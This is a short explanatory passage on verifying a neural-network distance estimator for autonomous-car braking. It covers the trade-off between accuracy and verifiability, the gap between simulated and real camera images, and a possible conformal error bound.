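The colour test also used a simpler distance network, which is easier to verify than the original. Its average error was 38 cm, compared with 17 cm for the original. About ten hours of computation was enough to verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate estimator and one that is practical to verify.

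The proof applies to a real car only if every real image leads to a braking command within the range that the verifier computed from the generated images, and the car and its brakes behave as the equations predict. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the image model entirely on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to a real camera. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the colour model scored 0.82 and the earlier generator scored 0.49. This score is an average, so it could stay high even if the model missed the glare that makes the network misjudge the distance.

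An engineer could narrow this gap by comparing the network's estimates on real images with its estimates on generated images of the same states. The verification could then include a conformal bound on the difference as an extra error. That bound would again hold only if the real images used for calibration were exchangeable with those encountered on the road.
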